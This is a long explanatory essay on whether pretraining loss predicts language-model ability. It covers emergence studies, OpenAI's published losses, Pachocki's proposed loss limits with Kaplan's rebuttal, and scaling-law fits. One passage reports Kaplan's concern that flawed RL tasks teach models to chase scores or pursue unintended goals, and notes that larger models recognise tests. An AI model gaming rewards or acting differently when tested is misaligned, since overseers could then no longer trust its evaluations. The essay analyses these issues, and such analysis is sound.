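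In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, from scratch on the same English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores on 12 benchmarks, whatever their size. As loss fell, scores on eight of the benchmarks improved steadily from the start. On the other four, all exams or mathematics word problems, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 (in natural logarithms), and then began to improve.

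For the exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability a model gave to the correct choice, which has no all-or-nothing threshold. That probability also stayed flat until the same point, so at least some jumps are not caused by the scoring method. The value 2.2 applies only to that mixture of text and that way of splitting it into tokens.

Later work suggests that chance plays a large part. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a model with half a billion parameters, replaced some of its final parts with random numbers, and retrained it on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times with different random numbers. When MMLU made up 10 percent of the mixture, the runs fell into two groups. One scored near zero because it had not learned to answer in multiple-choice form, and the other scored at least 25 percent, the level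 expected from guessing. The runs still fell into two groups when the researchers measured loss instead of right answers. With a model three times as large, all the runs scored around 25 percent or higher.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked at when such jumps happen during training. They used models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random starting points for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did, usually earlier. Each model that learned the task did so abruptly, when its attention (the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens to use) settled into the right pattern. Copying the attention patterns from just after the jump into the version from just before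 it produced most of the ability.

Both sides of the dispute were partly right. Strict scoring exaggerates many jumps, but individual models do acquire some skills abruptly, and larger models acquire them more reliably. When a plot shows only one model at each size, a gradual rise in the chance of learning a skill can look like a sudden jump. The average loss remains smooth because it combines thousands of such skills, most of them unrelated to the one a forecaster cares about. However, these experiments used small models and simple tasks, and it is unclear how much chance matters in the largest training runs, because nobody repeats those runs enough times to measure it.

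### How often loss predicts a score

Results for individual tasks are mixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39 percent). On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend, rose and then fell, or got worse as loss fell. The average over many tasks can still follow a neat line because these irregularities partly cancel out.

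The choice of test text could even reverse a conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared two training collections on CoQA, a benchmark of questions in conversation. At the same loss, one collection gave better scores when they measured loss on web text, and the other gave better scores when they measured it on computer code. The 39 percent figure could also differ in other experiments. The 46 tasks all came from one set of experiments, and scores on a commonsense benchmark that were erratic there followed a clean trend in another.

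Results are much more regular when the training data stay the same. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared over 6,000 saved copies of models to see how changing one ingredient at a time affected the relation between loss on general text and loss on benchmark answers. Changing the training data shifted the relation a lot, while changing the model's size, tokenizer or training settings shifted it little or not at all. Even replacing the Transformer with Mamba, a very different design, shifted it only slightly.

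*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result for different ways of stretching a limited supply of training text. When scores were plotted against bits per byte, all the runs fell on a single curve. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this pattern the perplexity-capability correspondence and rely on it to compare model designs using little compute. Lourie was also the first author of the 39 percent result, but the two positions are compatible because the newer work holds the data fixed and does not assume that anyone can predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss.

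One weakness of this evidence is that much of it uses the loss on correct answers instead of benchmark scores. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' formula, for example, fits a Mamba model's loss on a science exam even though the model never scores better than chance. A model can give the right answer more and more probability, which lowers the loss, long before it picks that answer.

Exceptions also occur among models trained on the same data. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small during training. Lower loss usually went with better results on later tasks, but in three of the five groups, some models with lower loss did worse. Outside ordinary language, *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that loss fell steadily with more data and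 computing power, but performance rose on only some chemistry tasks.

A single average can also hide damage to one skill. Developers often shrink a finished model by storing its parameters less precisely or deleting some of them. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) tested shrunken models on financial tasks. Perplexity on Wikipedia text ranked the models correctly on sorting documents into categories but incorrectly on answering questions about numbers. One model kept much of its skill at sorting documents but lost most of its skill with numbers.

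In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted benchmark accuracy directly from the computing power used in training, for models with up to 17 billion parameters. This extrapolated better than first predicting the loss and then predicting accuracy from it, because the errors of the two steps add up. If this result holds more widely, loss is a useful by-product of whatever makes models better, but forecasters may not need it to predict benchmark scores.

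*The Coverage Principle* (2025) proposes measuring a different quantity, the probability that a model gives to good answers. Suppose one model produces a correct proof once in 100 attempts and another once in 10,000. With 100 attempts each, the first has a 63 percent chance of finding a proof and the second has a 1 percent chance. Reinforcement learning can reward only answers the model produces, so the first model is a far better starting point. Yet the difference amounts to fewer than 7 bits on that proof, too small to notice in an average over billions of tokens, which is a reason to measure the probability directly. The paper's theory also implies that pretraining on next-token prediction tends to raise this probability.

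### What the correlation can support

More computing power tends to improve both loss and scores, whether or not one causes the other. A common correction estimates how closely loss and scores are related among models with equal computing power, but the result is very sensitive to the inputs. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of -0.93 between loss and scores. If computing power had a correlation of -0.90 with loss and 0.90 with scores, the corrected correlation would be -0.63. If those figures were -0.95 and 0.95, it would be only -0.28.

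Release dates add to the problem because newer models tend to have a lower loss, and their developers have also had more time to add training material that resembles popular benchmarks. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), earlier research found that training on the tested tasks can make scores look more predictable than they are, and mixes the effect of time into the comparison. A chart of models from 2022 to 2026 could therefore show a close relationship between loss and scores partly because developers learned what the tests contain.

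Some of these problems matter less to someone who only wants an indicator, since a barometer is useful even though it doesn't cause the weather. But if loss and benchmark scores move together because they share a common cause, loss stops working as an indicator when a developer improves one without the other. A developer has a reason to do that if its rivals or regulators judge it by loss.

"Intelligence" in these studies is also an average over benchmarks that the researchers chose. Huang and colleagues averaged five benchmarks of knowledge and commonsense, three of Python programming and four of mathematics, all with short questions. None of them required a model to work on a project for a week or learn an unfamiliar job. They also didn't measure intelligence as Chollet defines it, by how efficiently a system learns.

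Compression also involves more than one skill. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measured how well 80 base models compress newly published text of five broad types. Models that did well on one type generally did well on the others, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.97. After adjustment for each model's overall level, two clusters remained: models that were unusually good at scientific papers were also unusually good at code, and the same was true of news and fiction. The remaining correlation between code and news was practically zero. So there is a strong general factor, but a model's overall score is a poor guide to whether it leans toward programming or prose.

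An experiment could separate these causes better than any collection of public models:

1. Train models of several sizes on several different bodies of text, with at least ten random starting points for each combination, and save copies throughout. Training them all in the same period removes the effect of release date.
2. Compare copies that have the same bits per byte on fresh text but differ in size, and then copies that differ in training data. If scores differ at equal loss, something other than loss is affecting them.
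3. Lower the loss in a useless way. Some models could get extra training on website menus and legal boilerplate, which would improve their average on web pages. If their scores stay the same, a lower average loss is not enough to produce ability.
4. Give every model the same brief training in answer formats, and test it on several kinds of task that people wrote after the training data ended.
5. Fit the relation on half of the models and publish predictions for the other half before testing them.

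Du and colleagues have done much of the comparison across sizes, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues much of that across data. The useless improvement in step 3 would be the most informative addition, because it changes loss while leaving size, computing power and date almost unchanged. The main obstacle is cost. Ten copies of a small model are cheap to train, but the disputed abilities appear only in models too expensive to train ten times.

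## Using pretraining loss to compare the strongest models

The studies of benchmark scores used models that outsiders can download or train themselves. The strongest models are commercial, and their developers usually treat pretraining losses as trade secrets, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5, alongside Pachocki's essay. Anthropic published its own loss curve with Kaplan's reply on 4 December. These figures let researchers check the indicator claim on the strongest models.

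### Pachocki's argument

Pachocki calls a pretrained model a compressor. He wants to track its loss because he believes later techniques, from prompting to RL, draw out abilities the model already has. He also thinks loss will stay useful longer than benchmarks. GPT-4 had largely mastered the tests people used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and most current tests would be pointless for those older models.

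Pachocki associates particular abilities with particular losses on OpenAI's main test set:

| Loss | Perplexity | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 (probably GPT-6.2 Astra) | 2.1 | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematics problems |
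| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, not specified |

The name in the fourth row comes from *gw's Shortform*, where gw (2026) guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

The whole range of losses is surprisingly narrow. A model with a loss of 0.76 compresses the test set into a file only 23 percent smaller than GPT-3.5's. A model in the range where Pachocki expects the next abilities would need almost exactly one bit per token.

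Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which ability would appear at which loss, and this limits what the table can support. The table records what happened at OpenAI as loss fell. It fits the sufficiency claim, but a table with the same abilities in a different order would fit it too. His expectation for a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 is a prediction about timing, but he names no ability, so almost any impressive result would fulfil it.

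He concedes four weaknesses, which Mint reproduces. Developers train and test on different data, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It doesn't reflect advances made outside pretraining, such as chain-of-thought reasoning. And nobody knows the irreducible loss of the test set.

The unknown floor makes it hard to say how large any improvement is. If the floor is 0.60, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 removed 59 percent of the loss that a perfect predictor could avoid, and a further fall to 0.69 would remove 44 percent of what remains. If the floor is 0.30, those figures are 33 and 15 percent. Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller gains in loss will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. If so, loss would become a less practical indicator, because measurement errors that hardly matter today would hide important differences.

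Pachocki therefore proposes shared limits: developers would agree not to go below a certain loss, considered alongside other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

### What the test set can and cannot register

OpenAI's test set is a fixed sample of its own internal code, which it keeps out of training. Private code has an advantage over public web pages, because rival developers can't train on it by accident. But the test set contains only code, and models can rank differently on code and English. CodeLlama compressed programs better than Llama 2 did but Wikipedia worse. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, expects some future gains to come from working out how much code to put in the training data.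 A developer that increased the share of code would probably lower its loss on this test set by more than its loss on English.

Low loss also doesn't mean that a model's output is correct, an objection PYMNTS attributes to researchers at Google DeepMind. For example, if a programmer at OpenAI made a mistake in a line of the test set, a model that predicts the mistake gets a lower loss on that line than one that predicts the correct version. The best predictor of human code would have to model both correct code and the mistakes people make. Getting it to produce only correct code is a separate job, and loss doesn't measure how well a developer has done it.

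thezvi mentions a further problem. OpenAI used one tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and another, with a larger vocabulary, from GPT-4o onwards, and the published chart may not correct for the change. As with Qwen, a larger vocabulary tends to raise the loss per token. Suppose the new tokens are 5 percent longer on this code. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would then be equivalent to about 0.956 per new token. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, whose loss is 0.904, would be 5.4 percent instead of the 0.7 percent that the raw figures suggest.

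Loss in OpenAI's data starts falling much faster in early 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. A change of tokenizer in 2024 can't have caused a steep fall in 2026, but it could have made the earlier years look flatter than they were and so exaggerated the contrast.

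The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. A small test set alone would probably not produce a bend, because every model is tested on the same passages, and an unusually hard or easy sample would affect them all similarly. A change in training data is a more plausible cause. If OpenAI trained its 2026 models on much more code of this kind, their loss on it would fall faster than their loss on other text. OpenAI could check this by publishing the same 13 models' losses on recent English prose, in bits per byte.

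The bend could also be real and have an ordinary explanation. Gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI credits the fall mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. Raschka would like to see a chart of loss against computing power, which would help separate the effects of better methods from those of larger training runs.

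### Comparing one company with another

Microsoft has provided the only direct comparison between developers. It tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission, and measured a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Both companies use the same tokenizer, so Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, calls the numbers directly comparable.

The two scores are comparable as measures of compression, but the test may still favour OpenAI. A company that holds back part of its codebase for testing might train on the rest, which would familiarise its models with its internal libraries and naming habits. MAI-2 would not have seen these before, so an equal score would mean that it is the better general predictor. A useful check would be to give MAI-2 and GPT-5.6's base model the same later training and then test them on the same benchmarks. If loss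 is a good indicator across companies, the two should score about the same.

Suleyman describes access to OpenAI's test set as a special case and expects that developers will need to use other test data and measure loss in bits per byte. Anthropic's figures illustrate the problem, because each company measures loss on its own code. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), readers can therefore compare only the slopes of the two curves, not their levels.

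Even comparing the slopes of the two curves can be misleading. Suppose half the tokens in one company's test set are boilerplate that every model predicts almost perfectly. Those tokens add almost nothing to the total loss, so both the average loss and its yearly fall are about half what they would be without the boilerplate. Percentage declines avoid this problem, but they still depend on how close each test set's loss is to its unknown floor. The two curves are more useful for comparing when progress sped up or slowed down than for deciding which company improved more.

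### The gap that reinforcement learning opens

Kaplan grants that loss can forecast the strength of a model after pretraining. His objection concerns finished models. He compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his figures. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* gives that group's own public scores for the same models, with a range of uncertainty, and they agree well:

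| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9–130.6) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130.0 (none given) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.1 (129.0–139.1) |
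| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.6 (138.1–143.5) |

(Epoch AI lists Claude 3.6 Sonnet as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its GPT-4o score here is for the May 2024 version.)

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on Anthropic's index. Epoch AI puts GPT-3.5 and the first GPT-4 only about 7 points apart. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but ranks third in capability, and its range on Epoch AI's index doesn't overlap with o3's. Across the four models, the correlation between loss and Anthropic's scores is about 0.08, whereas Huang and colleagues found -0.93 among base models. Kaplan chose these cases to make his point, so 0.08 is not an estimate for commercial models in general, but the cases are clear enough to show that loss alone can't rank finished models.

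The Claude figures are weaker evidence. Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.6 Sonnet includes 130, so its small gain over Claude 3.5 could be noise. Claude 3.7, however, is clearly ahead of Claude 3.5.

Loss still looks like a reasonable indicator of ability for models with similar later training. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both lack the extensive training in step-by-step reasoning that o1 and o3 received. In the table, GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scores 10 points higher. Improvements in later training probably account for some of that gap, although Epoch AI's scores for GPT-4o rose by only 1.5 points between its May and November 2024 versions.

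Judging roughly from that pair, a 0.01 reduction in loss corresponds to about 3.6 points. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 would then correspond to a reduction of about 0.06, or nearly three years of progress at the rate that Cotra and Denain measured before 2026. A conversion rate based on two models is very uncertain, and comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 gives only about 0.9 points per 0.01. But at either conversion rate, the effect of later training is large compared with any change visible in OpenAI's loss curve between 2023 and 2025.

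Part of the gap comes from letting models reason before they answer. Epoch AI tested o1 and o3 at their high reasoning setting and let Claude 3.7 Sonnet use up to 64,000 tokens for thinking. Loss measures each prediction without letting the model write out intermediate steps first. In a research note of 5 December, METR proposed that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and that this might explain why OpenAI's loss curve bends in 2026 while two capability indices do not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports. The explanation could hold if models gained mostly from longer reasoning in 2024 and 2025 and more from pretraining in 2026, because an index that includes both kinds of gain could then rise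 steadily throughout.

Pachocki can accept all of these numbers and answer that RL merely drew out o3's abilities. But if every gain at constant loss counts as drawing out abilities, no such gain could be evidence against his view. In Raschka's similar version, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it.

The two accounts lead to different predictions about other base models. If loss measures how much ability RL can draw out of a base model, the RL that produced o3 should produce a better model than o3 when applied to GPT-4.5's base model. If RL mostly teaches new abilities, the choice of base model should matter much less. A developer could take three base models with different losses, give each the same RL with three different amounts of computing power, and compare the results. If Pachocki is right,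 models with higher losses will level off at lower scores, however much RL they receive.

Existing models give only hints about where such a ceiling might be. GPT-5.2's loss is close to GPT-4's, yet Epoch AI scores it at 152, about 26 points above the first GPT-4 and 5 above o3. So if GPT-4-level pretraining has a ceiling, o3 had not reached it. But OpenAI's models produced groundbreaking mathematics only after loss fell to about 0.76, so better pretraining may have made possible what years of additional RL had not. Training after pretraining also improved over the same period, so public data can't show how much each contributed.

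Without an experiment like the one with three base models, the jump from GPT-4o to o3 counts neither for nor against the sufficiency claim.

### What happens when the measure becomes a limit

Kaplan also appeals to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. Under Pachocki's proposal, a developer near an agreed limit would want its model's loss to look high, rather than low as it would when advertising the model.

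Kaplan gives two ways to change the measured loss, which are reorganising training and changing the test format. Suppose the limit is 0.76 and a new model's true loss is 0.75. If the tester adds an unfamiliar layout that makes 1 percent of the tokens harder by 2 units of loss each, the average rises by 0.02 to 0.77 and the model passes, although its abilities haven't changed. The developer could also move much of the code in its training data from pretraining to a later stage and measure the base model before that stage begins. Pachocki notes that new methods can blur the boundary between training phases. A workable limit would have to specify the test format and define which saved copy of a model counts as the base model.

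Kaplan's other objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward RL. With a limit of 0.89, for example, OpenAI could have released o3 but not the weaker GPT-4.5. Kaplan thinks this shift could be dangerous because flawed RL tasks can teach models to chase scores or pursue goals their developers did not intend.

As support, he points to Anthropic's automated scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The scores fall as the pretrained model gets larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Four models are too few to separate the effect of pretraining from that of their other differences, and Kaplan cautions that larger models are also better at recognising tests. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers waiting at a limit could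 use the time to find better training methods and then improve very quickly once the limit moved.

Loss still has an advantage over computing power, another common basis for limits. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, and many used far fewer. A limit at 10^26 operations would have missed most of them. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus argued, in a personal capacity, that much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently, which lowers loss but leaves the number of operations unchanged.

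Kaplan proposes combining several measures, including a capability index for finished models and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Unlike loss, the index includes the gains from RL, but it depends on benchmarks that become less useful over time, and a developer can measure it only after most of the training is complete. A developer can measure a base model's loss before RL begins, in time to decide how much RL to do.

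### Measuring a whole system in bits

Kaplan's table lists the base model's loss but the finished system's capability score. GPT-4o and o1 have equal losses and unequal abilities, but a defender of the identity claim can object that nobody measured how well o1 itself compresses anything. *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) proposes a measure that would answer this objection. The measure covers the model together with its tools, the program that runs it, and any search or checking it does.

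A sender and a recipient both know the task. The sender also knows a target answer and transmits the shortest message that lets the recipient's system reproduce it. The measured length includes only the message. The two must agree in advance on what counts as reproducing the target, which might mean matching the exact moves of a chess game or producing any protein sequence that passes the same functional checks.

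When the answer has to be exact, the method uses arithmetic coding, and tools can shorten the code by improving the model's probabilities. For example, if a chess model gives 20 percent of its probability to illegal moves, a rule-checker that removes those moves raises the probability of each legal one by a quarter. This saves 0.32 bits per move, or about 13 bits over 40 moves.

When many different answers would be acceptable, Qin and Zhang use a method called seed coding. A seed is a number that determines the random numbers a model uses to choose its tokens. If the sender and receiver run the same system with the same seed, they get the same output. The sender tries a fixed list of seeds until one produces an acceptable answer, then sends that seed's position in the list. With 1,024 seeds, this takes 10 bits. If none works, the sender uses arithmetic coding to send the target answer instead.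 One extra bit indicates which method the sender used.

This measure can distinguish systems that ordinary tests cannot. Of the two models described earlier, A produces a correct proof once in 100 attempts and B once in 10,000. On a test of 200 such problems with one attempt each, A would typically solve two and B none. With 1,024 seeds, A almost always finds a proof, while B finds one less than 10 percent of the time. If the fallback takes 3,000 bits, the average code length is about 11 bits for A and 2,710 for B. RL that raised B to A's level would therefore cut B's code length from about 2,710 bits to 11, but the pretraining loss would not change.

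But the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. With 100,000 seeds, recording the position takes 17 bits and both systems almost always succeed, so A needs 18.0 bits and B needs 18.1. A ranking in bits therefore means little unless everyone uses the same budget of attempts. Qin and Zhang treat this budget as part of the definition.

They also define a component's value as the average number of bits it saves. Someone could use this to find out whether a better score came from the model, a search tool or a checker. The answer can depend on the order in which components are added. If a retriever and a calculator can each supply the same missing fact, whichever is added first gets all the credit.

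Qin and Zhang tested the idea on reversed text, chess moves, protein sequences, question answering with retrieved documents, and stories for which the recipient had to reconstruct the meaning but not the exact wording. Adding tools or other components shortened the code in all five settings. They describe these as small, controlled experiments meant to show how the measure works, not an evaluation of real products.

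The reversed text shows that fewer bits don't necessarily mean more intelligence. A tool that reverses a string shortens the compressed message by letting the model predict text in its normal order, but reversing a string takes one line of ordinary programming. Retrieval can distort the comparison more. The system itself doesn't count toward the message's length, so a retriever that already holds the target answers could reduce the message to almost nothing. This is the same trick as a compressor that contains a copy of Wikipedia, and the remedy for both is to test on material newer than anything in the system.

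Qin and Zhang assume that a stronger system needs fewer bits, so their experiments don't test that idea. OpenAI could test it by giving GPT-4o, o1 and o3 the same new problems, tools and number of attempts, then comparing the code lengths with independent capability scores. The encoder and decoder must both be able to replay every step, so the models couldn't search the live web. If the code lengths ranked the three models correctly where pretraining loss fails to, the indicator claim would extend to models trained with RL, though with a much broader meaning of "compression" than Pachocki's.

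## Reading a scaling law and turning it into a trend over time

Anyone who wants to use loss as a forecast has to predict the loss of a model that doesn't exist yet. Developers do this by training a series of small models, fitting a formula to their losses and extending it to larger ones. The most widely used formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an infinitely large model with unlimited data. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model being too small to capture every pattern in the text. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on too little text. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* also attributes this term to training for too few steps. The two terms together are the reducible loss. A and B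 determine how large the terms are, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

Chinchilla, for example, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 per parameter. With one set of constants from 2024, the formula gives it a loss of 1.974, which is a floor of 1.817 plus a reducible loss of 0.157. About half of the reducible loss comes from limited size and half from limited data. By this estimate, scaling could lower Chinchilla's loss by at most 8 percent.

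### How the fits changed from 2020 to 2024

Jared Kaplan and his colleagues published the first widely used scaling laws in 2020, in OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Their formula had no term for a minimum loss, so it implied that loss could in principle fall to zero. They advised developers to use most of any extra computing power for larger models and comparatively little for more text.

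In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind disagreed. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and training text should grow at the same rate. They trained Chinchilla to demonstrate this. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes later attempts to explain the disagreement. One attributes it to Kaplan's parameter counts, which left out the embedding parameters. These turn tokens into lists of numbers and make up a large share of a small model's parameters.

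Hoffmann's team had used three methods, and the one that fitted the formula above didn't agree with the other two. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again:

| Fit | Floor E | Size exponent α | Data exponent β | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
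| Hoffmann's team, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.339 | 0.285 | About 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.348 | 0.366 | About 20 |

The 2022 fit had two errors. The published paper rounded β to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13 percent too large at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program also stopped before it found the best constants, because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them. Hoffmann's team confirmed this second error. It also made the reported error margins far too narrow, since margins that small would have required about 600,000 training runs. The refit agrees with the 20 tokens per parameter that Chinchilla used, so the practical advice from 2022 held up better than the constants.

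### What the newer fits say

The Chinchilla formula assumes that extra text lowers the loss of a small model by as much as that of a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this at Meta on two collections of 404 and 134 training runs and found that it isn't so. Increasing size and data together helps more than the separate terms imply. They therefore raised the sum of the two terms to a power k, which brings back a feature of Kaplan's formula:

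L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. On three large runs well outside the smaller collection, the average error fell from 5.17 to 0.70 percent. Even a fit to only the runs that needed the least computing power, with about a fifth of the compute, missed by just 1.15 percent. On the other collection's largest runs, the error fell only slightly, from 2.46 to 2.31 percent.

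Errors of a few percent matter because most of the loss is a floor that scaling can't reduce. Five percent of Chinchilla's loss is about 0.1, which is more than half of its reducible loss. The choice of formula also affects how developers spend their money. Videau and colleagues find that, at the scale of the largest current training runs, the recommended ratio of text to parameters differs by a factor of 100 between the two formulas.

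The floor is especially hard to estimate, because a lower floor with slow improvement can fit the same points as a higher floor with fast improvement. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to models of particle collisions and could only narrow the floor to between 0 and about 0.2. Leaving the floor out is worse. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), doing so for six language models changed the size exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the mean squared error almost ten times as large. With a floor, the familiar straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes should also become a curve that flattens as the loss approaches the floor.

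Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, tested how much this matters for a forecast. They took four real sets of training runs and fitted the Chinchilla formula in the standard way, starting the search from 3,125 combinations of constants. They then looked for other constants that fitted the data at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the computing power of the largest run. The predicted computing power needed to reach a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 for one set of runs and up to 146 for another.

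Some of that spread comes from poor searching, since the standard fits had errors 2 to 180 percent above the best possible. Mlodozeniec and Frei measured this with a method that divides all possible constants into boxes and calculates the lowest error that any fit in each box could have. It discards every box that can't beat the best fit so far and splits the rest into smaller boxes. Even a perfect search wouldn't remove the spread, because two fits to artificial data with errors within 1 percent of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75. A scaling law predicts the next model up well, but a single predicted loss for a model hundreds of times beyond the data means almost nothing without a range.

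### Why loss follows a power law

*Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) attributes the power law to the data more than to the networks. Natural datasets contain a few very common patterns and a long tail of increasingly rare ones, and a larger model learns more of the rare ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model still has 10 percent of its avoidable loss left after learning the 100 most common patterns, 5 percent after 400, and 2.5 percent after 1,600. If the number of patterns a model can hold is proportional to its size, halving the loss takes a model four times as large, which is a power law with an exponent of 1/2. This result depends on a long tail of rare patterns. If each pattern were half as common as the one before, each extra pattern would halve the remaining loss, and a model would need to grow much less to improve by the same amount.

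In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted the value of the data exponent from two properties of a text collection, without fitting any parameters. They measured how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as the distance between them grows, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the context gets longer.

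Roughly, four times as much text halves the random error in a measured correlation, so a model can detect correlations half as strong, which usually involve tokens further apart. The model can then use a longer stretch of context, and the second measurement gives the resulting fall in loss. The predictions closely matched the exponents of models that Cagnetta and colleagues trained on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. This is much stronger evidence than an explanation devised after the fact, but the theory covers only the case where data are the limit, so it does not predict the exponent for model size.

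One explanation for why the exponents are so small is geometric. If a model predicts new cases from similar ones it has seen, its error depends on how far away the nearest similar case is. Halving that distance takes twice as many examples along a line, four times as many on a flat surface and 1,024 times as many in a space with ten dimensions. This explanation and the one based on rare patterns could both be partly right.

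If the exponents come mainly from the data, a better network design will usually lower A and B but leave α and β about the same. Changing the mix of training text may change the exponents too, and an old fit would then no longer apply.

### What it costs to halve the reducible loss

The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. With Hoffmann's rounded exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, the cost of halving the reducible loss works out like this:

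1. Halving the size term takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times as many parameters.
2. Halving the data term takes 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9, times as many tokens.
3. The computing power therefore grows by 7.7 × 11.9, or about 90 times.

With the exponents from the 2024 refit, the first two factors are 7.3 and 6.7, so the total is about 50 times. If the developer had already balanced size and data optimally, no other route would use less compute.

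Under the refit, halving Chinchilla's reducible loss would take a model with about 510 billion parameters trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, and would lower the total loss from 1.97 to 1.90. The next halving would again take about 50 times the computing power, or 2,400 times Chinchilla's, and would lower the total loss by only another 0.04.

### Adding the clock

The formula has no time variable, so it gives a trend over time only if the inputs grow, and the speed of that trend depends on how fast they grow.

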